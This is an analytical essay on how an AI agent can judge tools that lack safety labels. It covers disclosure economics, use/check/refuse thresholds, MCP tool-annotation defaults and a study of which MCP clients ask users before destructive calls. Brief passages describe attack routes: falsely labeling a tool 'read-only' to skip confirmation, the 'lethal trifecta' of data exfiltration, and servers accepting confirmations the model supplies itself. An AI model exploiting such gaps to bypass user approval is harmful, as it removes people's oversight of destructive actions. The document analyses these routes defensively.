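Sometimes the audience takes away whatever a supplier would gain from disclosure. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which the receiver sets the terms after seeing the evidence. For example, if a factory shows its full safety record to the only insurer in town, the insurer can offer a policy that is barely worth buying. Since the factory never gains by revealing everything, unraveling fails. Many outcomes are possible, from full disclosure to none, so silence has no fixed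 meaning. An agent that negotiates prices can avoid this problem by letting safe suppliers keep part of the benefit.

Finally, attackers may read the label. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies public advice from an AI system that can't tell defenders from attackers. In one of the paper's games, two players each search one of two places for a treasure. A defender who alone knows where it is wins three-quarters of its value on average. If both players know, the defender gets half, which is no better than if neither knew. The paper proves that, in a broad class of conflicts, public advice that always lets the defender find its best strategy also lets the attacker find its own.

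A security report that lists a tool's weaknesses can also help attackers, so a supplier can have a good reason not to publish one. That reason is much weaker for a summary score. Mattsson and colleagues show that revealing part of the information can sometimes help the defender without helping the attacker. The agent's owner could ask for the score alone, or for the full report in confidence. If the supplier refuses both, it can't easily justify the refusal by citing the risk of attack.

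### What the agent has to estimate

All these reasons affect the likelihood ratio through four quantities. Let $u_D$ and $u_S$ be the shares of dangerous and safe items that have no result, and let $h_D$ and $h_S$ be the shares of the remaining dangerous and safe items whose suppliers withhold the result. Then

$$\frac{P(O \mid D)}{P(O \mid S)} = \frac{u_D + (1-u_D)\,h_D}{u_S + (1-u_S)\,h_S}$$

The table assumes that one item in ten is dangerous and that no dangerous item has a label.

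| Market | Safe items with no result ($u_S$) | Withheld among the other safe items ($h_S$) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a silent item is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory test, free label | 1% | 0% | 100 | 92% |
| Common test, cheap label | 25% | 20% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Rare test, expensive label | 80% | 50% | 1.1 | 11% |

The agent can estimate how many items have no result from the signs described earlier, such as whether suppliers must pass a test before they can sell. It should also consider whether careless suppliers are less likely to test, which would make $u_D$ larger than $u_S$. To estimate $h_S$, it needs to know how the label's cost compares with what a good result would earn, and who else would read the label. A small penalty for hiding results lowers $h_S$ first, because suppliers with the least damaging results are the first to disclose, and only a heavy penalty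 lowers $h_D$.

The agent can sometimes infer $q$ from what it observes. In Dye's model with evenly spread results, the share of silent suppliers is $\sqrt{q}$, so if 30% are silent, about 9% have no result and the other 21% are hiding one. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) point out in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* that $q$ can also be inferred from a company's share price after it stays silent, if investors price it as the model predicts. Both methods give wrong estimates if some suppliers are silent because disclosure is costly. A label costing 0.15 would also keep 30% of suppliers silent, even if all of them had a result.

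If the agent can estimate only one thing, it should estimate how often safe items lack the label. If half of all safe items are unlabeled, a missing label can at most double the odds of danger, no matter how many suppliers of dangerous items hide their results.

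## When the supplier did not test, or shows only some results

In the models so far, some suppliers lacked a result by chance. But suppliers usually decide whether to test, and one that suspects a bad result may prefer not to know. Others run many tests and show only those that went well. Either way, the agent doesn't know whether the supplier has no other results or a dozen failures it hasn't shown.

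### The price of a secret test

*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of an owner selling a plot of land to home builders. The land is worth 1 if it is stable enough for a house and 0 otherwise, and everyone, including the owner, thinks it is stable with probability 3/4. An engineer can find out for a fee. The builders can't see whether the owner has hired the engineer, and the owner can hide a bad report.

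Suppose the builders assume that an owner with no report hasn't tested, so they pay 3/4. The owner can then secretly buy a report, sell for 1 by showing it if it is good, and still get 3/4 by hiding it if it is bad. This earns an extra 1/4 with probability 3/4, or 3/16 on average. If the report costs less than 3/16, the owner will buy it, so the builders' assumption is wrong and an owner's claim not to have tested isn't credible.

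If an item is safe with probability $p$ and the agent assumes that silent suppliers haven't tested, a secret test raises the agent's estimate of the item's safety by $p(1-p)$ on average. Suppose again that one tool in ten is dangerous, and that raising the estimate from 0 to 1 would bring the supplier $10,000. The secret test is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × $10,000, or $900.

| Price of the test | What suppliers do | Probability that a silent supplier's tool is dangerous |
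|---|---|---|
| Below $900 | All test | 100% |
| $900 to $9,000 | All test if the agent expects it, and none do otherwise | 100% or 10% |
| Above $9,000 | None test | 10% |

In the middle range, if an agent treats unlabeled tools as dangerous, testing is worth $9,000 on average to a supplier, so every supplier tests and the agent's assumption is correct. If the agent treats them as untested, testing is worth only $900, so no supplier tests and that assumption is also correct.

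### Duties to disclose

Requiring suppliers to publish every result they have can discourage them from testing. In 1985 the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied a seller who doesn't know a product's quality and can run a test that reveals it. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) reports their finding that the seller tests and discloses the result if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test if disclosure is mandatory.

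When disclosure is voluntary, the agent can't tell a supplier that hasn't tested from one that is hiding a bad result, so suppliers have a strong reason to test. If suppliers must disclose their results, silence means that a supplier hasn't tested, not that it is hiding something. The supplier then has no reason to pay for a test, because testing can't raise the agent's estimate on average.

Suppose the test costs $100 for half of our 1,000 suppliers and $10,000 for the rest, whether or not their tools are dangerous. With no duty to disclose, the 500 suppliers with the $100 test use it, show 450 good results and hide 50 bad ones. That leaves 550 unlabeled tools, of which 100, or 18%, are dangerous. If a duty to disclose is perfectly enforced, nobody tests, and 10% of the 1,000 unlabeled tools are dangerous. A missing label is less worrying under the duty, but the agent no longer knows which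 450 tools are safe.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) finds a less extreme effect. In its model, firms can use test results to set better prices, so some test even when they must disclose what they find. Fewer test than under voluntary disclosure. Either system can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives consumers every result that exists, while voluntary disclosure leads to more results, including more good ones that firms publish.

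Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring the tests too, but they don't know enough to specify every test worth running. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require mattress makers to test for fire resistance, but not for toxic smoke. An agent should be much more suspicious of a missing fire result than of a missing smoke result, because the maker may never have tested for smoke.

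Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes firms less willing to look for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

What the supplier knows before testing also matters. Bar-Gill and Porat explain in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017) that Shavell (1994) found a duty to disclose ideal when buyer and seller start out equally informed. They show that it is not ideal when the seller already knows more. Polinsky and Shavell add that if firms have some idea of their own risks, a decision not to test suggests above-average danger even under a duty to disclose.

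### Testing in public and in private

Suppliers also test less when the agent can see whether they do. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that a seller would skip a costly test if buyers could see the choice, but may take the same test in secret. The seller gains nothing on average in either case, but in secret the chance of a good result tempts it to test, and buyers know this.

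The agent can therefore be better off when it cannot see whether a supplier tested. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, find that the reader of the evidence never does worse when testing is hidden, and does better whenever hidden testing produces any information. When testing is visible, a supplier can commit to staying ignorant. If the agent promised to trust suppliers who could prove they had never tested, it would give them a reason not to test.

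If several tests are available, the agent may not know which one a silent supplier took. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the agent should assume the supplier took the test that makes silence look worst. Suppose there are two free tests, one that gives a usable result 50% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If suppliers hide bad results, 18% of silent suppliers' tools are dangerous when suppliers take the first test, and 53% are when they take the second.

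If the agent assumes that suppliers take the first test, it treats a silent supplier's tool as 82% likely to be safe. A supplier that secretly takes the second test can show a good result 81% of the time and gets the 82% estimate otherwise. The agent's estimate for that supplier's tools then averages about 97%, although only 90% of tools are safe. Every supplier would want to do this, so the agent's assumption would soon be wrong, and only the 53% estimate would remain correct.

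Secrecy also affects how hard a test the supplier chooses. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which a quarter of items are good, and the only available label proves that an item has at least a 50% chance of being good. A supplier that designs its test in secret will choose one that gives passing items exactly a 50% chance of being good, because a stricter test is harder to pass and earns the same label. If there is also a label for a 90% chance, and the agent rewards it well enough, the supplier switches to a test strict enough to earn it. An agent that wants harder tests should therefore accept labels that distinguish them from easy ones, and reward the labels for harder tests more.

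A label may also describe the test behind it, as in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023). In this model, a test sometimes produces no evidence. If that happens often, the supplier chooses a pass/fail test, and it sets a higher pass mark when it chooses in secret than when the reader can see the choice.

### When "we never tested" is bad news

An agent should treat "we never tested" like a bad result if the supplier could have tested cheaply and in secret, and a good result would have earned it much more than the test cost. For example, a company that sells a tool to thousands of businesses and says it never ran a $100 security scan probably either ran the scan and disliked the result, or had a reason to expect a bad one.

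The same statement is believable from a hobbyist who gives a tool away, because a good result would earn them nothing. It is also believable if the agent would have seen the supplier testing, or if the supplier had an enforced duty to publish the result. The test may also be unfinished. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that buyers pay less for uncertified products but don't assume those products failed, because certification may be too expensive or still pending.

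The AI developers Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, which scored zero on the transparency index's five risk indicators, are harder to judge. Some risk tests must cost very little compared with building a flagship model, which makes it more likely that a developer chose not to learn the risks or hid what it found. But if few customers choose a model for its risk results, a good result would earn the developer little, so it might not have bothered to test. To decide between these explanations, an agent would need to know both what the tests cost and how much customers care about the results.

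### Files that imitate a safer item

A supplier with many results can mislead an agent without faking any of them. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models a supplier that has a large set of genuine results and can leave out any it likes. Gao shows that the supplier's best strategy is to imitate a better state of the world. It chooses which state to claim, then drops results until the rest have the proportions that state would naturally produce.

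For example, suppose a safe tool passes 95% of its tests and a dangerous one passes 50%. The supplier of a dangerous tool runs 1,000 tests and gets 500 passes and 500 failures. It deletes 474 of the failures and shows the agent the other 526 results, of which 95% are passes. A safe tool that had taken 526 tests would typically produce the same results.

How strongly this file suggests safety depends on how many suppliers could have run about twice as many tests as they show. If the file includes every test the supplier ran, it is overwhelming evidence of safety, because a dangerous tool would almost never pass 500 of 526 tests. Suppose instead that half of all suppliers run 526 tests and half run 1,000, whether or not their tools are dangerous. Suppliers of safe tools then produce this file if they ran 526 tests, and suppliers of dangerous tools produce it if they ran 1,000. The file is equally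 common for safe and dangerous tools, so the probability of danger stays at 10%. If only one supplier in ten runs 1,000 tests, the probability falls to 1.2%.

The trick fails if the agent knows that the supplier ran 1,000 tests, because a supplier with 474 more passes would have shown them. Gao finds that suppliers can't mislead anyone if the amount of data is known, and that they gain more from imitation the more uncertain readers are about that amount. This benefits suppliers that have a lot of data on dangerous items. It harms suppliers that have little data on safe items, who are still suspected after showing everything they have.

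A few failures in the file shouldn't reassure the agent either, since the supplier can leave them in to make the file look natural. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds something similar for hedge funds. These funds often trade privately before accepting outside investors, and a manager can hide the early part of this record. Some managers include early losses that they could have hidden, but investors think no better of them for it. Investors also remain suspicious no matter how long the record is, because the full record might be longer.

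### Three passes

The number of tests matters just as much when a listing has room for only a few results. Suppose a listing has room for three results and shows three passes. As before, one tool in ten is dangerous. A safe tool passes each test with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests.

If the supplier ran exactly three tests, a dangerous tool would pass them all with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, and a safe one with probability $0.95^3$, or 85.7%. If it ran ten and picked three passes, it only needed at least three passes out of ten. A dangerous tool manages this with probability

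$$1 - \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{1024} = 94.5\%$$

and a safe one almost always does. The likelihood ratio in the table is for seeing three passes, not for a missing label.

| Tests run | Three passes if dangerous | Three passes if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 85.7% | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| Ten | 94.5% | Almost 100% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Three or ten, equally likely | 53.5% | 92.9% | 0.58 | 6.0% |

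Three passes out of three reduce the probability of danger from 10% to 1.6%, while three passes chosen from ten barely change it.

The result is very different if the listing has room for all ten results and the agent knows that the supplier ran ten tests. A supplier with more passes would have shown them, so the tool must have failed the other seven tests. A dangerous tool gets exactly three passes in ten about 12% of the time, and a safe one about once in 12 million, so the tool is almost certainly dangerous.

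A complete record with one failure can be better evidence of safety than a short, perfect one. If the supplier shows all ten results and nine are passes, the probability that the tool is dangerous is 0.3%, compared with 1.6% for three passes out of three. An agent that rejected any tool with a visible failure would discard some of its best evidence and encourage suppliers to hide failures.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the supplier runs the same test ten times on a program that always behaves the same way, it will get ten identical results and have nothing to choose from. Selection is a bigger problem when results vary by chance or when the tests cover different situations.

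### What the agent should ask for

The simplest request is for **the number of tests run**, including tests on earlier versions, which would let the agent see which row of the table applies. But the supplier can lie about the number even if it can't forge a result. Asking may also reduce testing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) describes a 2009 model by Henry in which suppliers may do extra research when its amount is hidden, to offset readers' suspicion of selective reporting.

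**A plan registered in advance** is harder to manipulate. Before testing, the supplier gives a public registry a dated list of the tests it will run. If the list has ten tests and the supplier later shows three passes, the agent can see that seven results are missing. Once the tests are due to be finished, the agent can treat the missing results as failures unless the supplier can explain why they are missing. A supplier could still run the tests privately first and register only those it knows the tool will pass. Registration therefore works best when an outside laboratory keeps the test cases secret until the supplier has registered.

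Even a rule about the order of results would help. Lou studies a supplier that can stop showing results at any point but cannot skip any before then. A dangerous tool passes its first three tests only one time in eight, no matter how many more the supplier runs. If the agent asks for the first three results and can check that they were the first, three passes again lower the probability of danger to 1.6%.

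The agent can also ask for **a statement from the testing laboratory** about how many tests it ran on the item and what it found. The laboratory has its own records and, if the supplier pays the same fee whether the item passes or fails, less reason to hide failures. But it can vouch only for its own tests, and the supplier may have tried several laboratories. A registry that covers all of them would show the tests from each one.

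Testers may not want to give such statements, because they can profit from secrecy. In the land example, suppose the land is stable if it has no sinkholes or if its soil is compact enough, and each condition holds with probability one half. Haghpanah and colleagues show that the engineer can be sure of earning almost 1/4 by selling separate reports on sinkholes and soil, compared with almost 3/16 from a single report on stability. This works because the builders can't see which reports the owner bought.

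The agent should also name the results it needs. A house in this example needs only one of the two good properties, so one good report is enough. A taller building needs both, so if the owner shows only a good sinkhole report, the builders can reasonably suspect that the soil report was bad. Safety usually requires several good properties together, as the taller building does. A file-tidying tool must not delete the wrong files or send files to strangers, so if its supplier shows only a good result on deletion, our assistant should ask for the result on leaks.

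## Choosing the default action for unlabeled items

The default action is what an agent does with an item that has no label. Once the agent has estimated how likely the item is to be dangerous, it can use the item, refuse it, or check it first.

### Use, refuse or check

Suppose that using a safe item brings a benefit $G$, using a dangerous one does harm $L$, and refusing brings nothing. If the item is dangerous with probability $p$, the expected payoff from using it is

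$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

This is above zero when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose our assistant's owner values a tidy folder at 1 and would lose 4 if a tool destroyed the files. If the assistant can't check the tool, it should use the tool when the probability of danger is below 20% and refuse it otherwise.

Now suppose the assistant can read the tool's code, which costs $k$ and always reveals whether the tool is dangerous. It pays $k$ either way and then uses the tool only if it is safe, so its expected payoff is

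$$(1-p)\,G - k$$

Checking is better than using the tool without checking if the harm it prevents, $pL$, exceeds $k$. It is better than refusing if the benefit it makes possible, $(1-p)G$, exceeds $k$. If $k$ is 0.2, the assistant should use the tool without checking when $p$ is below $k/L$, or 5%, check when $p$ is between 5% and $1-k/G$, or 80%, and refuse when $p$ is higher. Checking helps most when $p$ is 20%, where it is worth 0.6 and both using the tool without checking and refusing are worth nothing.

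An agent that can check rarely needs a precise estimate of the likelihood ratio of omission. If one tool in ten is dangerous, the assistant would check a tool even before noticing that its label was missing, and the omission would change that decision only if the ratio were below about 0.5 or above 36. An assistant that can't check would switch from using the tool to refusing it at a ratio of 2.25, so a fairly small error in its estimate could lead it to the wrong action.

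### Other stakes

The cutoffs move when the harm changes or when the payoff from refusing, $V$, isn't zero. An agent that can't check should use the item if $p$ is below $(G-V)/(G+L)$. One that can check should do so when $p$ is between $k/(L+V)$ and $1-k/(G-V)$, use the item below that range, and refuse above it. The table keeps $G$ at 1 and $k$ at 0.2.

| Situation | $L$ | $V$ | No check possible: use below | Check possible: use below | Check possible: refuse above |
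|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a folder | 4 | 0 | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| The folder holds the only copy of a company's accounts | 99 | 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
| A labeled tool would do the job half as well | 4 | 0.5 | 10% | 4.4% | 60% |
| Doing nothing leaves a security hole open | 4 | −2 | 60% | 10% | 93% |

If a check is perfect, greater harm doesn't lower the probability of danger at which the agent should give up on checking, because the check prevents the harm however large it is. Greater harm does lower that point if the check is imperfect, because some dangerous tools pass. If reading the code misses one dangerous tool in four, the assistant should check the tool in the first row only when the probability that it is dangerous is between 6.7% and 40%. Above 40%, too many dangerous tools would pass.

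The assistant can also limit the harm instead of looking for the danger. Suppose that backing up the folder first adds a loss of 0.05 and reduces the harm from 4 to 0.25, the trouble of restoring the files. The assistant should then make a backup and use the tool if the probability of danger is between 1.3% and 60%, and read the code only if it is between 60% and 80%. A backup doesn't help if the tool sends the files to strangers, but the assistant could prevent that by running the tool in a sealed environment with no network connection.

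### Caution without suspicion

Under these cutoffs, a cautious default can be right even when an item is probably safe. For example, if 25% of unlabeled tools are dangerous, an assistant that can't check them should refuse them all.

For the same reason, nobody should read a default as an estimate. An owner who sees an assistant refuse every unlabeled tool can't tell whether it estimates that 25% of them are dangerous or 90%. The assistant can also make this mistake. If it logs each tool it refused as "dangerous" and later uses the log to estimate how many unlabeled tools are dangerous, it will treat its own caution as evidence. It should record the action and the estimated probability separately.

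### When the agent doesn't know why labels are missing

An agent that doesn't know the missingness mechanism may only be able to give a range for the probability of danger. Suppose the range is 5% to 60%, and the agent can't check. The regret in the table is the difference between the agent's payoff and the best payoff it could have got by knowing the true probability.

| Action | Payoff if danger is 5% | Payoff if danger is 60% | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
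|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.75 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

To use **expected value**, the agent must put weights on the possible probabilities. If it weights the range evenly, the average is 32.5%, so using the tool has an expected payoff of −0.625 and the agent should refuse. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true probability is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 60%, the average is 10.5% and the agent should use the tool. With only those two possibilities, the agent should refuse if the chance of 60% is above about 27%.

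Under the **worst-case payoff** criterion, the agent chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It can't lose anything by refusing but could lose 2 by using the tool, so it should refuse. This criterion needs no weights, but it doesn't account for the benefits the agent gives up by refusing. The agent would also refuse if the range were 0% to 21%, because 21% is just above the 20% cutoff.

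**Minimax regret** chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret from using the tool is 2, the loss if the danger is 60%. The maximum regret from refusing is 0.75, the gain missed if the danger is 5%, so the agent should refuse. When the only options are to use or refuse, this criterion gives the same answer as comparing the midpoint of the range, here 32.5%, with the 20% cutoff.

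The criteria can disagree. If the range were 5% to 30%, using the tool could lose 0.5, so the default under the worst-case criterion would still be to refuse. But the largest regret would be 0.5 from using the tool and 0.75 from refusing, so the default under minimax regret would be to use it. The default would also be to use it under expected value with even weights, because the average is 17.5%.

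Expected value suits an agent that meets many unlabeled items, can survive a few losses and has some evidence for its weights. The worst-case criterion is easier to defend if a single loss would be ruinous and the agent can do without the item. Minimax regret counts missed benefits and needs no weights, but its result depends on the ends of the range, which may be guesses.

If the agent can check, and checking reduces the payoff by 0.2, then checking is the best action under all three criteria, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. The expected value of checking is 0.75 if the danger is 5% and 0.2 if it is 60%, and no other action does better anywhere in that range. Using the tool is equally good only if the agent is certain that the danger is exactly 5%.

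### The default in MCP

When a tool has none of the four hints defined by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the default is to assume the riskier answer for each. In their March blog post, MCP's maintainers match each hint to something the client can do. It can skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry a failed call if repeating it is safe, and examine the output of a tool that reaches outside systems. A client that follows the default can still call an unlabeled tool, but it asks the user first, doesn't automatically retry a failed call, and distrusts the output.

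The maintainers made the hints optional so that suppliers could write a server without much work, and they chose cautious defaults. Cautious defaults suit optional hints because many tools will be unlabeled, and if clients treated those tools as harmless, the suppliers who took the least care over labeling would face the least scrutiny.

"Potentially destructive" describes what a tool can do, not how likely it is to do harm. A tool that deletes the files its user wanted deleted is destructive but working properly. Under the default, the client should therefore assume that a mistaken call could do serious harm, which makes $L$ large without implying anything about $p$.

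The main objection is that a client can't rely on hints from a server it doesn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who took part in the original design discussion, argued that clients should ignore such hints altogether. This is a stronger objection to acting on hints than to the default for missing ones. If a client ignores an untrusted server's "read-only" hint, it can treat the hint as missing and apply the same cautious default. It could also safely act on a "destructive" hint from that server, because doing so would only make it more careful.

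Deciding whom to trust is the harder problem. The maintainers report that most clients treat every server a user installs as trusted. In those clients, a false "read-only" hint could switch off the confirmation dialog for any server the user was persuaded to install.

A default for each tool also misses the dangers of combining tools. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A tool that searches email may be fairly safe until the same session includes a tool that can send data out. A client could handle this by blocking tools that reach outside systems, including unlabeled ones, once the session has accessed private data.

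### Changes since March 2026

The July 28 revision of the specification did not change the default. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints, and the protocol's reference for the Python version of the July schema gives the same four defaults.

Another change in that revision makes the "unsafe to repeat" default more important. If the connection breaks while a remote server is sending its response, the client must now resend the request as a new one. The list of changes includes no exception for tools that are unsafe to repeat. If a payment tool had already made the payment before the connection broke, the second request could cause a duplicate payment.

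The maintainers have also set up a group to review the hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, lists four draft proposals under discussion. The group can recommend changes to the specification but can't make them. Smith (2026), in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*, reports that new MCP features let suppliers require human approval before risky actions, but a supplier that never fills in the hints may not require approval either.

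### What client programs do with unlabeled tools

The July specification from the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but doesn't require it. In November 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues, in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of 41 popular open-source clients (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents) to see what they do before an ordinary tool call.

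| What the program does by default | Programs |
|---|---|
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides whether to ask from the tool's hints | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 |
| Runs the tool without any approval step | 32 |

In 39 of the 41 programs, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. The programs that ask the user would have asked anyway, and the rest ignore the hint. VS Code, a programming editor, does skip the question for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, comes closest to applying the protocol's default, because it asks unless a tool's hints mark it as safe.

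A server can also ask the user for approval by sending a question through the client program. To see how often either side asks, Yao and colleagues took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and sampled tools that could do lasting damage, for example by deleting data, sending messages or moving money. They paired 269 of these tools with each client program. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, neither the program nor the server required a person's approval by default before the tool ran.

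Servers and client applications each tend to leave the confirmation of destructive calls to the other. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, and most of the client applications don't gate these calls either. The developers of one mapping server explain that they skip confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves."

The 60.7% figure depends on which programs the researchers include. It fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose behavior they took from the documentation. The 60.7% figure also gives a little-used program the same weight as one with millions of users, and it doesn't count users who have changed their settings. Language models did most of the classifying of tools. Two people who checked a sample disagreed with the models about whether five of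 56 tools were destructive. In each case, the models had counted as destructive an action that the people thought was reversible or harmless.

### The cost of asking more often

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every program asked the user for approval unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, which is roughly what MCP's default already recommends. The share of pairs with no approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. If the programs instead relayed every question from a server, the share would fall only to 56.7%, because few servers send questions.

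In the remaining 5.4%, the destructive tool is falsely labeled as safe. A cautious default for missing labels can't catch a false label. The figure is probably too low, because the program that searched the code for destructive tools missed many of them. Including those raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 client programs.

The stricter rule would also interrupt users much more often. Some tools that the search program flagged as potentially destructive turned out to be harmless. At present, users of the 25 applications would have to approve 32.5% of the pairs involving these tools, compared with 82.6% under the stricter rule.

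Suppose a user's assistant makes 100 calls, 10 to destructive tools and 90 to these harmless ones, and the shares of pairs also hold for calls. The stricter rule would produce about 51 extra prompts, six of them for destructive calls. If answering a prompt counts as a loss of 0.01, on the scale where losing the files is a loss of 4, the extra prompts add up to a loss of 0.51. The prompts are worth it if there is more than about a one-in-eight chance that those six calls include a harmful mistake the user would catch.

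But prompt fatigue may lead users to stop reading prompts if they see too many. The applications currently ask the user about roughly 35% of destructive pairs, and under the stricter rule they would ask about 95%. The stricter rule would stop more harmful calls unless users became less than 37% as likely to catch one when asked. If users now catch nine out of ten harmful calls they are asked about, they would have to catch at least one in three under the stricter rule. Yao and colleagues recorded whether each application asks, but didn't measure whether users read the prompts.

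People seem to find the prompts tiresome. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer to run tools in a sealed environment. Users can often choose "always allow", which removes the check for harmful calls as well as harmless ones.

A client can reduce the number of prompts without giving up the cautious default. It could run an unlabeled tool on a copy of the folder and ask the owner once, showing a list of the files that the tool would delete. This gives the owner one specific question instead of 50 vague ones. Labels from trusted suppliers would help too, because many of the prompts for harmless tools appear only because nobody has labeled the tools as safe. (How suppliers respond to a default is the subject of the next section.)

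### Fail-safe defaults

Sometimes the agent can't ask anyone and has to rely on a default. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless someone has explicitly allowed it. This makes mistakes easier to find. If the system wrongly denies access, a user will probably complain and someone can fix it, but if it wrongly allows access, nobody may notice.

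Many MCP servers don't fail safe when they can't get a user's approval. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the client program can't relay the question, 38 refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation that the AI model can supply itself. Codex CLI did fail safe when the researchers ran it with no user present and asked it to delete a note. It refused because nobody could approve the call.

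Applying the principle everywhere would stop a lot of useful work. If every destructive tool refused to act unless its server could get an answer from the user, 79.4% of the pairs across all 41 client programs would end in refusal. These include 14.4% in which the client program had already obtained the user's approval, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a client program declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

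Refusing is also safe only when doing nothing is safe. If our assistant is tidying the folder while its owner is asleep, it can leave the unlabeled tool alone until morning, and the only harm is an untidy folder. If it is looking after a server under attack and the only available fix has no test report, waiting could do more harm than using the fix.

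## Making a rule that strategic omitters cannot exploit

An agent can correctly estimate the danger of unlabeled tools and still lose by acting on that estimate. If it uses unlabeled tools, it rewards strategic omitters, suppliers who withhold a bad result to get better treatment.

Suppose that suppliers have tested 600 of the 1,000 tools in a registry, and that they can't forge the scores. As before, using a safe tool brings a benefit of 1 and using a dangerous one does harm of 4. The agent can't check the tools itself.

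| Tools | Number | Share that are safe | Payoff from using one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 400 | 95% | 0.75 |
| Low score | 200 | 20% | −3 |
| Never tested | 400 | 85% | 0.25 |

As long as every supplier with a score shows it, the agent should use the high-scoring tools and the untested ones, and refuse the rest. This rule's average value over all 1,000 tools is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40.

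The suppliers of the 200 low-scoring tools then notice that the agent uses tools with no score, and they delete their scores. The agent now sees 600 unlabeled tools, of which 220 (37%, up from 15%) are dangerous. If the agent keeps using them, the rule yields −0.20 per tool. Refusing every unlabeled tool yields 0.30, although the agent then rejects 340 safe tools that nobody has tested.

The rule can fail even if most low scorers disclose their scores. If a share $h$ of them hide their scores, the rule yields $0.40 - 0.60h$, so refusing unlabeled tools is better once more than one in six hide. Hiding matters less when low scores are rare. If there were only 30 low-scoring tools and the same 400 untested ones, the agent should use unlabeled tools even if all 30 scores were hidden.

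### Truthful rules

A decision rule is truthful if showing more evidence never leads to worse treatment. The rule that failed isn't truthful, because a supplier with a low score does worse by showing it.

To put this formally, let $f(x)$ be 1 if the agent uses a tool whose listing is $x$ and 0 if it refuses. Write $x \to x'$ if a supplier can turn listing $x$ into $x'$ by leaving something out. The rule is truthful if

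$$f(x) \ge f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x \to x'$$

In our registry, an agent that uses unlabeled tools must therefore also use tools with low scores. An agent's best choices are then to use every tool, which yields −0.20, or only the high scorers, which yields 0.30.

In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) worked out how to find good truthful rules from records. Their main example is a college that accepts scores from either of two entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. The college wants to accept an applicant who took only the ACT and did well. But if it does, an applicant with a good ACT score and a bad SAT score can withhold the SAT score and get in too.

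If suppliers respond to any rule in their own best interest, an agent loses nothing by considering only truthful rules, because every other rule has a truthful equivalent with the same results. Under the failed rule, for instance, the agent ends up using all 1,000 tools, just as it would under a rule of using everything. If some low scorers show their scores anyway, the agent can do better than the truthful equivalent by refusing those tools.

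### The minimum-cut method

When there are only a few possible listings, the agent can find the best truthful rule by solving a standard network problem called minimum cut. The problem is to find the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal stops all flow from one point, the source, to another, the sink.

Each possible listing is a point in the network. A link from the source to the listing has a capacity equal to the harm from using the tools with that listing, and a link from the listing to the sink has a capacity equal to the benefit lost by refusing them. Every cut must remove at least one of these two links. Removing the source link means using the tools, and removing the sink link means refusing them.

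| Listing | Cost of using (4 per dangerous tool) | Cost of refusing (1 per safe tool) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 | 380 |
| Low score | 640 | 40 |
| No score | 240 | 340 |

Taking the lower-cost action in each row would cost 80 + 40 + 240, or 360, but this is the rule that failed. To exclude it, the method adds a link of infinite cost from $x$ to $x'$ whenever a supplier can turn $x$ into $x'$ by withholding something. A cut that refused low scorers but used unlabeled tools would have to remove one of these links. The lowest-cost cut that leaves these links in place uses only the high scorers and costs 80 + 40 + 340, or 460. Using everything would cost 960.

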